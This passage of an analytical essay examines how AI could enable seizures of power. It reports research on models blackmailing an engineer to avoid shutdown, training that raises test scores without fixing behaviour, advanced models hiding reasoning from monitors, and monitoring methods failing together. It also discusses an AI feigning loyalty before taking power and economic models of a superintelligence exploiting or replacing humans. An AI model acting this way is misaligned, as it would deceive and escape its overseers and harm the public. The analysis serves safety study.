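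Forethought thinks safeguards would help even though a leader who wanted to seize power could try to remove them first. A government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company by itself, and legislators who receive information about a project will resist losing it. Some leaders might seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. Powerful people also have a reason to agree on safeguards early, before they know which of them will be in a position to take over. This reason is weaker for someone who already expects to lead the winning project.

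The safeguards also have drawbacks. Security checks slow research, and giving more people access to dangerous AI raises the chance that one of them will misuse it, which was Bostrom's worry about easy nukes. As a compromise, Forethought proposes releasing most abilities widely but sharing the most dangerous ones only with several branches of government and trusted outsiders.

A single project could reduce the pressure to hurry and make AI easier to protect from theft. Forethought still advises against centralising AI unless other risks make it necessary. If a government centralises it, courts, legislators and preferably allied countries should oversee the project, and several organisations should be able to sell access to its AI.

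### If the AI serves nobody

A plotter might also be wrong about whom his AI obeys. Forethought describes a coup that succeeds with help from an AI that only pretends to be loyal and later takes power for itself. The coordinator would then be a misaligned AI that no human controls. How likely this is depends on whether developers can give an AI the aims they intend and whether those aims hold in new situations.

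Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In fictional dilemmas, some earlier AI models had misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to train this behaviour out of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Without this training, the model misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average across three such tests.

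They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced the rate almost to zero with much less data, although the AI in those examples had no temptation to resist.

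Training an AI on situations similar to its tests can hide a problem without solving it. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training improved test scores but not the results of separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Governing the world would be very unlike any situation in an AI's training, so good test scores would be weak evidence of how it would behave with that power.

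Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about AIs behaving well. Together, the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and improvements of this kind survived later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a related method. A model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did about as well on realistic tests as one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. The researchers called these early negative results, and other versions of the method might still work.

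In December Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His remarks are consistent with the May results, which showed that some kinds of training carry over much better than others, but they suggest that the better methods had not solved the problem.

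More powerful models may be harder to check. On 24 November the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the sources were mainly concerned that training that rewards a model for passing tests can teach it to cheat on them, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn...* quotes one researcher's prediction, from the Axios report, that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

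The sources were anonymous, and their accounts don't show how often the models deceived anyone. Both companies replied that they might slow their releases. But only a company's own staff can use an unreleased model, so holding it back for safety can increase the risk from exclusive access. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

In January Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits could identify a model that researchers had trained to sabotage the company openly. A model that hid its aims would be harder to catch. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on safety research, warns that methods of monitoring and control may all fail at around the same point, when people can no longer recognise harmful behaviour even after someone has pointed it out. If so, adding more of these methods would give less protection than it seems to.

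### Whether self-interest would restrain it

Even an AI that doesn't care about people might have reasons to treat them tolerably. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines a superintelligence that wants zinc to make paperclips, in a world where humans own the zinc. He considers four situations:

- Humans can punish the AI for stealing, and doing so costs them less than the theft. The AI buys the zinc.
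- The AI is too strong to punish, but people can move to a rival AI's territory. It takes some of their zinc and leaves them enough to make them stay.
- A single AI rules everyone, and nobody can leave. It taxes people instead of taking everything, because people who lose everything produce less in future.
- The AI has only one chance to take anything. People produce just enough for themselves, so there is little to steal, and the AI must pay in advance if it wants more.

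A coordinator with no rivals is in the third situation. Thompson draws here on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit who settles in one place, unlike one passing through, has a reason to tax the people there moderately. Hobbes made much the same argument about kings.

Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything this year, *s* what it then gets in each later year, and *T* what it could get every year from taxes. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be how much it values something next year compared with the same thing now. Taxing pays at least as well as stealing if

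*T* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*), which means *δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*).

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, *δ* must be at least 0.67. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because it can make backups and has no natural lifespan. He warns that researchers who try to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals might instead encourage it to steal.

This model's standard for restraint is very low. Thompson points out that the same reasoning applies to an AI that enslaves people. The AI would give them food, healthcare and education if that made them more productive, and it would avoid torture only because torture lowers output.

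The argument also requires *T* to be larger than *s*, so people must produce more for the AI than it could get without them. Thompson thinks they would, because even an AI that was better at mining zinc might use its computing power for harder problems and leave the mining to humans. But humans need land, food and energy. Carvalho warns that machines might eventually use those resources so much more efficiently that it would be worth replacing people even in the work they do best.

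Suppose an AI takes everything now and gets 10 a year for the next nine years. From the tenth year, robots have replaced the people, and the AI gets 60 a year. The table compares the present value of the AI's options, using the same invented figures as before.

| How much the AI values next year (*δ*) | Tax people for ever | Take everything, no robots | Take everything, robots from year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
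| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | 110 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 140 | 167 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 1,090 | 5,612 |

Without robots, patience protects people, as Thompson says. With robots, the AI in the middle row still taxes people, but the most patient AI does not, because it cares enough about the distant future to accept nine poor years first. It would do even better by taxing people until the robots were ready, so years of moderate rule would not show that it intended to keep ruling moderately.

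Thompson's other protections don't help much here. People can't move to a rival if the coordinator rules everywhere, and refusing to work doesn't threaten an AI that doesn't need workers. Thompson suggests that people could pay an indifferent AI to pollute less, but they would need something it wanted and couldn't take. A human ruler with an obedient AI workforce would have no more reason for restraint than the AI, unless he cared about his subjects.

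### Whether AI could refuse as people do

If neither supporters nor self-interest restrained a ruler, the AI's refusal to help might. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It notes that people who seized power in the past needed help from many soldiers, officials and citizens, any of whom could refuse. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with a seizure of power too, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

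To judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold whoever is seeking power to account, and whether they are acting openly. Claude should never help with the most extreme attempts, such as one to gain illegitimate control over a whole society, whatever the argument.

OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec. The 2025 version stated that humanity should control how people use AI, and that OpenAI would not allow anyone to use its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent within limits set by the company, and those limits matter a great deal if the human intends to seize power.

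Such rules are hard to apply in a real constitutional crisis, when a president and a court may each accuse the other of breaking the law. Soldiers face the same difficulty, but they don't all reach the same conclusion. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 12 per cent. If 20 copies of one AI model replace them and all make the same decision, the chance stays at 90 per cent.

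Good training could make the AI safer than the officers, for example by reducing its chance of obeying a plotter to 1 per cent. But the plotter can try again with a different story. If he makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of working, he has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If he approached 100 generals instead, he would probably be arrested before he had finished.

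The generals can report the plotter, whereas Askell and colleagues ask Claude, for now, not to report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, because they don't yet trust its judgement enough. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec also told models not to enforce the law on their own initiative by whistleblowing. That caution is reasonable, since a false accusation by an AI could do a lot of harm, but it makes repeated attempts less risky for the plotter. Forethought proposes that companies record and review how people use their AI, and set up the AI to alert several independent parties if someone asks it for help with a coup.

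A plotter who controls the developer could simply train a version that doesn't refuse. Claude's constitution applies only to Anthropic's general-access models, and specialised ones may follow different rules. It also asks Claude to stop helping if Anthropic is guilty of extreme misconduct, but not to resist retraining even then. Anthropic has good reason for this, because an AI that resisted correction would be very dangerous if its aims were wrong. But it means the AI's refusal can protect the public only as long as other people prevent its owner from changing it.

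Forethought suggests a rule under which humans could still refuse some orders to use force. Autonomous weapons could fight foreign armies or hostile AI, but only human soldiers could use force against a country's own citizens. A government that wanted to fire on a crowd would still have to find people willing to do it. The rule would put a country at little disadvantage against its rivals, because its machines could still defend it. But the country would need human troops strong enough to make a difference if somebody ordered the machines to break the rule.
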